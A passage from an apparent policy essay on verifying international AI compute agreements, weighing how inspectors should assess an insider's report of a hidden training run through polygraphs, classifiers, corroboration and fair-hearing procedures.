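| Text classifier | Weakly | Only if she knows about it | Probably | Yes, if inspectors run it themselves | Barely |
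| Withheld evidence | Mainly for her own conduct | Yes, if the inspector never bluffs | As for any interview | Depends on the setting | Yes, from a recording |
| Checking her details | Yes, for the claim itself | Yes | As for any report | Depends on the details | Yes |

The column on lawfulness leaves out secrecy laws, which put the engineer at legal risk whatever method the inspectors use. The answers also depend on how inspectors carry out each method. An examiner who uses directed lies and skips the staged demonstration avoids most of the deception in the comparison question test. A text classifier fails the last criterion only because a state that saw how the classifier worked could coach planted sources to get past it.

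Protecting an informant's identity can conflict with letting the accused state respond. If the inspectorate relies on her polygraph result, the state would want to see the questions and the charts, and probably have its own expert examine her. The state can contest a fact about the site without involving her. For example, the inspectorate can write that Hall 2 seems to have drawn full power for six weeks and ask what was running there. The developer can answer with job records, which the inspectors can then check. The state gets a fair hearing without learning that anyone wrote to the inspectorate, provided the inspectors could have learned about the power use in some other way.

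A recording of an interview lets an outsider judge whether the inspector bluffed or led the engineer, but it also contains her voice and her story. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. The same judge could listen to the recording in private and tell the state only whether the interview was fair. The state would have to trust the judge, but it would have had a say in the appointment.

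How reliable an interview needs to be also depends on what the inspectorate does next. Baker and colleagues order the responses to an ambiguous finding from a request for clarification and a focused investigation up to more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of computers and partial penalties. An unconfirmed report from one insider may justify asking a question or moving a site up the list for a routine visit, but it should not by itself justify switching off a data centre, however honest the insider seemed.

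Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. One possible reason is that a formal accusation embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. If an AI inspectorate needed an accusation for every unscheduled visit, states might be just as reluctant to make one, and the inspectorate would then make little use of the reports it received.

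### Should the engineer be allowed to volunteer for a polygraph?

Suppose the engineer has left her company and her country and given the inspectorate her name. She has no documents, and the electricity company won't release its records, so she asks to take a polygraph test. The examiner would use directed lies, telling her to answer certain questions falsely for comparison. He would ask only about her own conduct and let her bring a lawyer and stop at any time. The inspectorate would promise not to hold a failure against her and would never show the result to the accused state. Refusing her request would seem condescending, since she is an adult who understands the risks.

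The test could also help the inspectorate decide where to use its scarce inspections. In the earlier example, half of 1,000 reports were false. If the inspectorate could visit only 100 of the sites and chose them at random, it would expect to find 50 hidden runs. If every source took the test and the inspectorate chose at random from the sites reported by the 648 who passed, it would expect to find 65. That would be a large gain, and the inspectorate would not have to accuse anyone of lying.

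But that calculation assumes that everyone takes the test. If it is voluntary, the people most willing to take it may be those whom a sponsor has prepared for it, since a sponsor would have good reason to send someone who asks for the test. Suppose all 150 coached sources volunteer, along with half of the 700 honest ones and none of the uncoached liars. If 80 percent of the coached sources and 84 percent of the honest ones pass, the inspectorate has 120 lies among 414 passes, or 29 percent. Before any testing, 30 percent of reports were lies, so the inspectors would learn almost nothing from a pass. These proportions are invented, and a larger share of the honest sources might volunteer, which would make a pass more informative.

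Such a test is also hard to keep voluntary. If a pass moves the engineer's report up the list, the reports of people who didn't take the test move down, even if the inspectorate promises not to penalise them. Many of those people will be anonymous or unable to reach an examiner safely. The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar point in 2014, when it ruled that authorities may not accept intimate films or "tests" that asylum seekers offer as proof that they are gay. It said that accepting them from some applicants would make others feel obliged to provide them too.

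If the engineer's pass counted in her favour, the accused state could also put someone forward, such as the developer's site manager. He might pass a test on whether there was an undeclared run because he was telling the truth, because the developer had not told him about it, or because someone had coached him. The inspectors would then have two contradictory passes, and the state could fairly call them biased if they believed only the engineer's.

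The inspectorate's use of the polygraph could also harm other insiders. A developer looking for the person who wrote to the inspectors would want to test its staff, and in a country without a law like the American one it may be free to do so. An employee who refused would find it harder to call the polygraph unreliable if the inspectorate used it too. Baker and colleagues are reluctant to see anyone improve lie detection because of this kind of abuse.

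The inspectors can get better evidence by asking her what she saw that someone else could confirm than by testing her. That person might be a supplier, a former colleague who has also left the company, or a contractor who repaired the cooling. In the earlier example, a report that the electricity records confirmed was more likely to be true than one whose author had passed the polygraph. If nobody can confirm anything, the inspectors can add the site to the next round of routine visits without deciding whether she is honest.
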